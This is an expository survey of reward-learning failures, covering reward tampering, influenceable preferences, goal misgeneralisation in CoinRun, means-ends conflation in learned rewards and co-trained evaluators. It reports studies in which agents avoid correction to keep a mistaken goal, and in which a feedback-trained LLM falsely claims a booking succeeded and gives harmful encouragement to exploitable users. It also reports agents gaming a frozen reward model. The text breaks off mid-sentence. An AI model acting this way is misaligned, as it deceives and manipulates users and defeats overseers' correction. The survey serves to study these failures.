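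In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) propose a partial solution: change what the agent optimises and leave the process open to correction. They study feedback tampering, in which an agent improperly influences the data or updates that train its reward function. In their grid example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Stepping on the user's square corrects the function, and two other squares let the agent change the value of rocks or diamonds between $-1$ and $+1$. An agent that maximises the reward it will observe sets both values to $+1$ and collects both rocks and diamonds.

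The alternative is for the agent at step $k$ to judge its plans by its current reward function. With parameters $\Theta_t$ at step $t$ and states $S_t$, it replaces the first of these objectives with the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

Rewriting the function no longer makes a plan look better, but the agent may still predict that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that an optimal agent which takes this into account avoids the user and keeps its mistaken goal. An agent that instead plans as though it will always pursue its current goal neither avoids the user nor changes the values. It passes through the user's square on its way, so it receives the correction and then gathers diamonds. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement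 Learners*, had already distinguished agents that anticipate changes to their own policy from agents that ignore them.

This largely answers the objection with respect to incentives. The agent's actions still affect which reward function it ends up with, so the process remains riggable, but the agent gains nothing by rigging it. Adding the steering term from the previous section to the agent's objective would remove this protection.

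The protection also requires that the reward function depend only on the state of the world and not itself affect that state. If other people could read the reward function, for example, the agent might change it to persuade them that the agent would cooperate. The agent has no reason to resist correction, but it also has no reason to seek correction or to protect its reward function from accidents.

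Uninfluenceable learners have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. An agent that treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed intended goal will visit a trustworthy user as soon as possible, and it can plan for several possible goals while it is uncertain. But it never observes the intended reward, so designers must specify how feedback relates to that reward. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent has an incentive to gather information about the goal, which could lead it to interrogate the user forcefully.

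### Hidden incentives that training can reveal

Planning as though the goal will never change works only while the training method also ignores the agent's influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that this condition can fail even when the reward stays the same. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own outputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by understanding its readers or by making them more predictable. An incentive is hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and experience, and revealed if it would.

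In one of their tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. After cooperating, it earns $\tfrac12$ for defecting and 0 for cooperating again. After defecting, it earns $-\tfrac12$ for defecting and $-1$ for cooperating. Defection therefore gains half a point now and loses one point in the next round. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should always defect, and agents trained with a simple policy gradient almost always did.

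Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, even though they were still trained only on immediate reward. Selection over several rounds favours learners that benefit from their own earlier cooperation. Cooperation survived even when selection happened after every round, because a learner that cooperates in one round probably also cooperated in the previous round and is now receiving the benefit.

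Q-learning, which learns action values directly, failed the test without such selection. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. If both previous moves were equally common, defection would earn an average reward of 0 and cooperation $-\tfrac12$. But an agent that usually repeats its previous move mostly defects after defecting, which earns a reward of $-\tfrac12$, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. The learned action values reflect this correlation, so a discount factor of zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

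To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited whichever learner came next. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the simple tests, except in some runs with small populations, where cooperation still reached 20%.

It did not work well in a simulated news service, where showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones and readers used the service more or less depending on what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate there, but also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. It caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and less at low accuracy. The simulation assumed that recommendations change people, so it doesn't measure how strong this effect is in reality, but it shows that changing the training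 method can lead a recommender to exploit the effect more.

### When the preferences themselves change

The grids with parents and diamonds each have a correct goal for the agent to discover. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. The standard formal model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has a single reward function. Their dynamic-reward version adds a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states, which include a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the agent's action can change the person as well as the world:

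$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at $-100$, but seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates further exposure at $+100$. If inaction counts as zero and the system adds up Bob's ratings at each moment, showing him the theories at every step breaks even after two steps and gains 100 after three. To maximize the total over any horizon longer than two steps, the system should always make Bob a believer. Natural Bob would want it never to do so, and no policy is best by both sets of preferences.

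Someone has to decide whose evaluation counts, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so.

| Notion of alignment | Evaluations that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at each moment | rewards influence that pays off later, as with Bob |
| Final reward | the person's at the end | ignores earlier objections, so it favours influencing Bob even over one step |
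| Initial reward | the person's at the start | can lock in old preferences or leave the person unhappy later |
| Natural-shifts reward | those the person would have had without the system | gives no weight to improvements beyond that course and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person's at each moment, with no change to the natural course of preferences | often permits only inaction |
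| Myopic reward | the person's at the current step alone | permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | one set chosen as correct | requires a contested choice and can still move the person away from that set |
| ParetoUD | all reachable ones, each of which must rate the policy at least as good as inaction | often permits only inaction |

A system that optimises a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life if he took it up. A system that optimises his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and stay one, even though he would later judge that life to be worth $-10$ per step.

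Changing the planning horizon does not solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a class of simple cases, that real-time reward favours influence over a long enough horizon if the influenced person gives higher ratings on average. A shorter horizon can exclude that gain, but also long-term harms. Clickbait raises a reader's immediate rating and erodes their trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead would avoid it.

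The natural-shifts notion resembles Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual remedy, since both rely on what would have happened without the agent's influence. In the envelope example, the agent follows the instructions people would have written anyway. But a tutor or therapy chatbot gets no credit for the changes of mind it is meant to bring about. Yet the mathematics alone cannot distinguish such changes from manipulation. Bob's ratings, for example, could equally describe someone who dislikes exercise until they take it up.

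Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids choosing between a person's possible selves by giving each a veto. But some of those selves may be reachable only through manipulation, and it is questionable whether they should be able to veto useful help. The examples are also deliberately simple and assume that the designers know every reward function. They prove that each notion can fail, but not that it usually would. An acceptable compromise may exist for a particular service even if no general rule does.

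### Language models trained on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained language model with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the current agent talked with other language models, which played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the agent on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They used the ratings directly, without a separate reward model.

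Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the agent tried to book a ticket and received an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, and the agent learned to leave out the risks. This second setting comes closest to Bob's case, because the agent changes the user's later ratings by changing what happens to the user. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic.

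They then ran conversations resembling therapy in which only some users were exploitable. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the agent learned to recognise those users and give it to them, while giving the others appropriate advice. This would be hard to see in the agent's average behaviour. The trained agents also often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

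The simulation made gullible users easier to recognize than they might be in practice, because the users' background descriptions implied whether they were gullible or independent. The researchers also designed the rating rules to be exploitable. The experiment therefore cannot show how often real users would reward manipulation, but it shows that a small exploitable minority can be enough for an agent to learn manipulation.

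Williams and colleagues also tested two remedies. Mixing safety data into training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the agents' scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using language models to find and remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better. In some settings, however, the agents learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

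## When actor and critic learn different goals

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct and it cannot influence that reward. The reward shapes behaviour only in the situations that training covers, and several goals may fit that behaviour equally well. In an actor-critic system, the actor and the value critic must each extrapolate beyond those situations, and they may do so differently.

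In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in simple video games. It occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. If the agent earns little because it gets stuck or wanders about, that is a failure of capability. For a goal to misgeneralise, training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and it must contain a proxy that correlates with the reward during training but not in the new environment.

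To make "appears to optimise" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through the environment. Either it pursued some reward $R$, or it followed a fixed rule $d$, called a device, that maps observations to actions without any goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

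The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward while $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. In a small grid, a path that led straight to the goal's old position was millions of times more probable under the agent explanation. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had only a 7% probability of coming from an agent. The researchers scripted these paths, so the test checks the definition rather than a trained system. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

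### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

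Training had not favoured fetching the coin over running right, because both earned the same reward in every level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents miss it much less often, and more random placement reduced the misses further. Even agents trained without any such levels were not completely indifferent to the coin, since they missed it less often than a policy that treated it as invisible would have.

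The proxy doesn't have to match the reward perfectly. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, agents learned to go to that corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

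In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

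### The actor runs past what the critic values

In these games, the wrong goal shows in the agent's behaviour, which comes from the actor. Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic in CoinRun. They compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also analysed which pixels influenced the estimate and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin.

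They then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through. The critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal should have stopped there or come back. Instead, it ran through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The actor's behavioural goal was to move right, while the critic's values favoured touching the wall. Neither matched the intended objective of reaching the coin.

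The actor and critic could split in this way because they learned different things during training. Each episode ended at the coin, so neither was trained on anything beyond the wall. The actor learned which direction to take from a given picture, and the critic learned how much reward to expect from it. What they learned can generalize differently to an unfamiliar picture, even though they shared most of their image-processing network.

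With more training in the altered levels, the critic's estimates would have begun to change the actor's behavior again. Suppose the critic's estimate is 9 at the wall and 6 beyond it. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, the step through the wall gives a temporal-difference error of $0.999 \times 6 - 9 \approx -3$, which would make the actor less likely to take it. At first, this co-adaptation would only teach the actor to stop at the wall, whether or not the coin was there, so the actor and critic would agree before either had learned the right goal.

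### Reading a goal from a value function

PPO uses the critic only during training, and the trained actor chooses its actions without it. The critic's value estimates are therefore evidence about the signal that trained the actor, but they do not directly show the agent's goal or what the actor will do in a new environment. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could misgeneralise even if its critic had learned the true value function.

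A high value is also different from a goal. Even a perfect critic would rate the area beside the wall highly in the training levels, because the coin was there and the dangers lay behind the agent. The estimate is revealing because it stayed high without the coin.

The experiment shows that an actor and a critic can learn different goals in the same training run, but it used only one environment, so it doesn't show how often this happens with other tasks, networks or algorithms. The 114 crossings are arrivals at the wall, not separately trained agents. "Move right" is only the best of the descriptions the researchers tested, and they accept that other proxies might explain the behaviour.

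### Learned rewards that mix means with ends

The agent with the keys treated a means as an end although its reward was correct. A learned reward can contain the same mistake from the start. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant observes her. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, health is her terminal goal, which she wants for its own sake, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, a means to health. An assistant that confuses the two will keep cooking vegetables when it could be looking for healthier ice cream.

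An environment with three states illustrates how much harm a small confusion can do. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental state gives $-1$, and the terminal state gives a large reward $M$. In the common state, an agent that tries to move to the instrumental state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. From the instrumental state it can stay or move to the terminal state, which sends it back to the common state. The human wants the highest average reward per step, and the best policy is always to try to move on.

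Let $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$. A full cycle lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns $100 - 1 = 99$, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy reward is correct except in the instrumental state, where it is $M/20 = 5$. Under the proxy, the cycle earns $105/102 \approx 1.03$ per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step, so an agent that maximises the proxy stays there forever. Its true reward is $-1$ per step, the worst average any policy can achieve.

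Such errors arise naturally because people take the future into account when they compare outcomes. The optimal value function $V_*$ measures how much better or worse than average the future looks from each state. In the example, it rates the instrumental state 97.1 points above the common state and the terminal state 99.0 points above it. By value, the means is worth nearly as much as the end. Marklund and colleagues describe confusion between the two as a proxy that, up to shifting and rescaling, equals

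$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. With $\beta = 0.03$, the proxy pays about 1.94 per step for staying in the instrumental state and about 1.00 for the full cycle. A mixture with only 3% value is thus enough to reverse the best policy.

The standard method for learning rewards from preferences can produce far more conflation than this. It assumes that people compare two short sequences of behaviour by the rewards within them. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also count the value of the state where each sequence ends:

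$$P(h \succ h') = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{t<T} r(s_t) + V_*(s_T) - \sum_{t<T'} r(s'_t) - V_*(s'_{T'})\right)$$

If each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting state, the starting reward cancels and only the values of the destinations matter. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data that link all the states, the learned reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant, which is complete conflation. With longer sequences, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. In the three-state example with $\epsilon = 0.01$, complete conflation leads to the worst policy for every $M$ above about 1.01.

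### Why a critic should value means

The numbers that cause this failure do no harm in the value critic, which is meant to estimate progress toward reward. The thermostat's critic assigns a value of 7.29 to a room at 65°F, although that temperature earns no reward, because the room is on its way to a comfortable temperature.

The effect of a state's value depends on how the program uses it. The actor learns from changes in value, so it receives credit for progress once. If an agent stays in the instrumental state, the two value terms in the temporal-difference error cancel, leaving the reward minus the average reward, $-1 - 0.97 = -1.97$. This negative error discourages the agent from waiting there. If the same value serves as the reward, the agent collects it again at every step it stays there. Marklund and colleagues cite 1999 work by Ng, Harada and Russell on ways to reward progress without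 changing which policy is best. Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that the optimal advantage function also preserves the best policies when it serves as the reward, but agents trained on learned approximations to it performed poorly.

The clearest practical example is from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent must climb a ladder to fetch a key. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, the learned reward was high as the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed at the top rung instead of going on. Completing the level would have ended the game and any further reward. A therapy chatbot could face a similar incentive if its reward came from comparisons of therapists' transcripts. It might keep leading a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder through brief exercises in resisting a compulsion, because a cured patient would stop coming back.

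This failure occurs only in environments where states with high reward are hard to revisit and states with high value but low reward are easy to revisit or stay in. Marklund and colleagues' proof that conflation leads to the worst policy covers only the three-state example, though their proof that preference learning can return $V_*$ as the reward also covers other environments. They acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. How often the problem occurs in language models is unknown.

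### Does reward become the goal?

Researchers also disagree about whether a trained agent will care about reward at all. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it usually will not. When an agent receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that led there, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. If the agent later discovers a button that delivers reward directly, it has no particular motive to press it, because its past rewards reinforced decisions about rubbish, not about reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

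In reply to the objection that training selects policies for high reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. CoinRun fits this argument well. If the goal object were the only red thing in every training level, selection would favour agents that seek red things as much as agents that seek reward.

The reply is weaker when reward and task performance diverge during training. If raters sometimes reward confidently stated fabrications, a summariser that aims to impress them will receive more reward than one that aims for accuracy. But the first summariser need not have the reward signal itself as a goal. Evidence that agents learn the goal of impressing raters does not establish that they learn the goal of seizing control of the scores.

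Theorems that guarantee convergence to the reward-maximising policy do not settle the matter either, because they typically require the agent to try every action often enough. Turner observes that a real agent would not, just as a sensible person does not try every addictive drug. An agent that never tries the reward button may never learn to press it. His essay leaves open how this applies to language models, which have already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He has since accepted that training could reinforce reward-seeking reasoning that is already present, though he still does not expect reinforcement learning alone to turn a model into a reward optimiser.

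Turner's argument concerns model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy without planning through a model of the world. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. A program that searches through possible futures and picks the one that an explicit reward function scores highest optimises that function by construction. Turner grants this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over all computable environments, but doubts that practical training comes close to it.

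Byrnes's *My AGI Threat Model* describes a planning agent that falls between these cases. The agent learns a model of the world, a value function, and a planner or actor. The value function assigns values to concepts in the world model, even abstract ones such as "differentiate both sides of the equation". Rewards update those values through some generalisation of temporal-difference learning, and the learning continues after deployment. If the planner favours plans that lead to highly valued things, the agent's goals lie in the value function.

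Turner and Byrnes disagree less than this contrast suggests. In both accounts, reward trains the agent without automatically becoming its goal, and where the goal lies depends largely on which learned part chooses the actions. In PPO, the actor alone chooses them, so the CoinRun agent could run past what its critic valued. In a planning agent, the value function helps make each decision, so inspecting it should reveal more about the agent's goal. The value function could still be wrong. A planner using the CoinRun critic would probably head for the wall and stay there until further learning lowered the wall's value.

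### Choosing levels that expose a wrong goal

If goals misgeneralise because training fails to separate them, designers can look for situations that do. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, let an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary looks for high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable return on a level $\theta$ and the return of the current policy $\pi$:

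$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

The agent is then trained to minimize its largest regret. This objective is called minimax regret, and training methods that use it are known as regret-based environment design.

Suppose a mouse learns to go to the top left corner of a maze, where cheese worth 1 point lies in 99% of training levels. Without discounting, the mouse loses at most 0.01 points on average by ignoring cheese elsewhere. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may therefore leave it with the wrong goal. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the mouse may earn nothing. In minimax training, an adversary would choose only levels with cheese elsewhere. The mouse's average regret would then be close to 1, so its policy would not qualify as nearly optimal.

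Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. With returns scaled between 0 and 1, ordinary training to within $\varepsilon$ of its optimum can leave the agent pursuing the proxy if the levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution. But any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret optimum comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return under any distribution of the same levels. The proof assumes that the policy can observe the whole level, and a weaker bound holds if it cannot.

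Regret works better here than training on the levels with the lowest return. An adversary that minimises return can choose mazes where the cheese is unreachable, and the agent learns nothing from them. Such mazes have zero regret because no policy could do better.

### Results and failures in three gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third had 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in separating levels. The researchers varied the share of separating levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents only on separating levels.

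Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% separating levels in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. Below these thresholds, the agents still scored highly on the proxy goal, so they had kept their skills.

Regret-based methods usually needed fewer separating levels. One, robust prioritised level replay, stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to create similar ones. In the corner game, every regret-based version learned the intended goal when only 1% of the underlying levels separated it from the proxy. ACCEL was robust in all three games at every share of separating levels above zero when it used exact regret, which a program computed by solving each maze.

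Exact regret is rarely available outside such simple games. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. Suppose a level has three chests but the agent has never opened more than one. If it now opens one every time, its estimated regret is zero, although it could open two more. In the keys game, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The estimate compared the agent only with its own past performance, so it gave the adversary no information about what the agent had never managed to do.

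The adversary also depends on finding separating levels. Each practical method failed once these levels became too rare, and replay cannot repeat a level that never appeared. In the main experiments, edits could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. In a further test that allowed this, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation even when the initial distribution contained no separating levels.

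All these experiments used a correct reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the unusual levels the adversary selects, but a learned reward is often least reliable there. If the reward gave more for keys than for chests, the adversary would select levels where the agent collected too few keys, and would train the wrong goal more thoroughly.

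## Evaluators trained alongside the agent

Some designs update a separate evaluator while the agent is still training, whereas iterated RLHF retrains the reward model only between rounds. An evaluator trained this way needs a steady supply of new labels, and the source of those labels largely determines whether the agent and evaluator improve together or learn the same mistakes.

### Imitating an expert

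Training an evaluator alongside the agent predates RLHF for language models. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) trained agents from recordings of an expert, with no predefined reward and no further access to the expert. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's actions from the expert's, and the agent earns reward for actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

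Ho and Ermon let a high output stand for the agent. The opposite convention, found in *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020), is easier to follow. There, $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that action $a$ in state $s$ came from the expert, and training looks for the solution of

$$\min_\pi \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)]$$

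Let $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ be how often the expert and the agent take action $a$ in state $s$. A discriminator fully trained against a fixed agent would output $D^* = d_E/(d_E + d_\pi)$. The agent's reward is $-\log(1-D)$.

Suppose an expert driver turns left at a certain junction 80% of the time, while the agent turns left 50% of the time. For a left turn, $D^* = 0.8/1.3 = 0.62$ and the reward is 0.96. For a right turn, $D^* = 0.2/0.7 = 0.29$ and the reward is 0.34. The agent therefore learns to turn left more often. If the discriminator stayed frozen, the agent would end up turning left every time. If the discriminator keeps learning, the two rewards become equal when the agent turns left 80% of the time, with $D^* = 0.5$ and a reward of 0.69 for both turns. At this equilibrium, the agent matches the expert and the discriminator does no better than chance at telling them apart.

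Training can swing around this point instead of settling on it. If the agent overshoots to 95% left turns, an updated discriminator gives a reward of 1.61 for a right turn and 0.61 for a left one, which pushes the agent back toward right turns. As with the actor and value critic, step sizes help determine whether the swings die out. Ho and Ermon limited how far each update could move the policy.

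*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) identifies another obstacle in GAIL's optional bonus for entropy, or varied behaviour. When the agent matches the expert's policy, the discriminator favours no action over another, but the bonus still pushes the agent towards randomness. In the driving example, a bonus with weight 0.1 moves the equilibrium from 80% left turns to about 76%. This explains why an agent may miss the expert's policy, but not why it oscillates. Ho and Ermon used the bonus in only one of their nine tasks.

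Luo and colleagues add a correction that pulls the discriminator's output towards one half, and report faster convergence and smaller oscillations on simulated robots. Their stability proof covers a one-step version that starts close to the solution. It also assumes that each action's probability can change independently, although the probabilities must sum to one.

On the harder simulated robots, Ho and Ermon's GAIL agents almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. They matched the expert on a humanoid, where an agent trained only to copy recorded actions never exceeded 60%. Training the evaluator alongside the agent is safe in GAIL to the extent that the expert recordings are good, because neither network can change them. If a task has no such recordings, the evaluator needs labels from another source.

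### Cooper and its rule-based checker

In mathematics, known answers can supply the labels. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the strengths and weaknesses of Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a known one. On a test set, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct, a precision of 96%. But it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct responses, or 63%, largely because it could not parse unusual formats. The responses it accepts can therefore be reliably labelled correct, but a learned reward model handles varied formats better.

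Cooper uses both in every training step:

1. The agent writes 16 responses to a question with a known answer.
2. The reward model receives the question, the known answer and each response, and gives the response a score between 0 and 1. GRPO updates the agent on these scores.
3. The program picks at random one response that Math-Verify accepts. An assistant language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and tries again if Math-Verify does not reject the result.
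4. The reward model trains on this pair with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The agent influences which correct responses enter the reward model's data, but not which answers count as correct. The labels for wrong responses are less reliable. On the same test set, 204 of the 738 responses that Math-Verify rejected were correct, so a rewrite that changed only the format of a correct response could be labeled wrong. The wrong examples come from the assistant rather than the agent, so if the agent discovers a wrong response that earns a high score, that response never appears in the training pairs as a mistake. The reward model has to learn from other examples to reject it.

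Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with two baselines, one using Math-Verify alone and the other using the same initial reward model without updates. They trained two small agents on 10,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
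| Math-Verify | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The paper reports an average of 38.9% for the frozen reward model with Qwen, which does not match the average of its five scores, though both figures show a collapse. With the frozen model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 at around step 120, while accuracy on one benchmark began to fall. Under Cooper, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. The frozen model had judged 89.4% of the test responses correctly before training, so high accuracy on a fixed test set did not prevent the agent from learning to exploit its errors. For the same reason, the steady 89.7% accuracy of Cooper's reward model shows that the updates did no general damage, but is weak evidence of how well it judged the agent's newest responses.

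Both runs began with the same reward model, so the updates account for the difference between them. But each update also used new labels from Math-Verify, and no experiment updated the reward model without them. Math-Verify alone came within about half a point of Cooper, so the practical gain was small. Cooper should be more useful in tasks where a checker can confirm some good answers but misses too many to serve as the reward.

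### Mutual-Taught and its own verdicts

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use neither known answers nor new human labels. They model their method on expectation-maximisation, a statistical technique that alternates between estimating a hidden quantity and refitting a model to the estimate. Here the hidden quantity is the ideal distribution of responses.

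To update the agent, the method has it write five responses to each prompt and scores them with the current reward model. The agent then trains on pairs of better and worse responses by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. To update the reward model, the method has the old and new agents answer the same prompts and labels the new agent's answer as the better one. The reward model restarts from its original weights and trains on these comparisons, mixed with some pairs that the original reward model ranked.

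Shi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model of the same size on about 60,000 prompts. Their main measure was the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares an agent's answers with those of a reference model. Two updates of the agent with Mutual-Taught raised the win rate from 23.1% to 54.1%. Iterative DPO with a frozen reward model reached 47.2%, even though it used all the prompts to train the agent, while Mutual-Taught reserved a third for the reward model. Leaving out the comparisons between old and new agents lowered Mutual-Taught's win rate by 6.3 points, to about the level of iterative DPO, so those comparisons seem to account for nearly all of its advantage.

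Nothing outside the loop verifies that the new answers are better. The old reward model trained the new agent, so if it overrates invented details, the new agent will write more of them and the next reward model will learn that they are an improvement. The two safeguards against this both rely on the reward model itself. One keeps the agent's checkpoint with the highest win rate over the previous agent, as judged by the reward model, and halts training if that rate is below 60%. The other discards pairs in which the reward model scores the new answer much lower than the old one.

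Suppose the new answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs and worse in 40, and the reward model confidently identifies half of the bad ones. Removing those 20 pairs cuts the share of wrong labels from 40% to 25%. The reward model did not confidently identify the other 20 wrong labels, so training on them can entrench its errors. The filter does keep pairs in which the reward model scores the old answer slightly higher, and these can correct the reward model if the new answer really is better.

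Shi and colleagues give a proof that expected reward never falls from one iteration to the next, but it assumes that the labels are unbiased, which is the point in question. The proof also measures progress by the learned reward, so a reward model that added a point to every score would count as an improvement.

One of their experiments shows how the safeguards can fail. They divided the agent's prompts into four parts and trained for four iterations. In the fourth iteration, the reward model still preferred the new agent in 57.7% of comparisons, but the agent's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 44.9% to 40.3%. The 60% threshold detected this decline, but a simple majority threshold of 50% would have missed it.

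The reward model also seems to have learned something useful. Shi and colleagues used it to train a different agent, Mistral-7B, which reached a win rate of 46.8%, compared with 42.0% under the original reward model. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a separate test of reward models, rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, almost entirely because it judged reasoning better. An error shared only with the original agent would not produce these gains. However, GPT-4's preferences are an imperfect measure of the intended objective.

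### ECHO and its frozen critic

An evaluator can also help the agent without setting its reward. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ECHO, a method for agents that perform long tasks. Its learned evaluator is a critique model, while the environment scores each attempt by a fixed rule, such as whether the agent bought a product that meets the user's requirements.

The agent first attempts the task and receives a score $s_o$. The critique model reads the attempt and its score and writes eight separate critiques. The agent then tries again with each critique in its instructions, and the environment gives each new attempt a score $s_r$. The agent trains on these new scores with GRPO, while the critique model trains with the same algorithm on the reward

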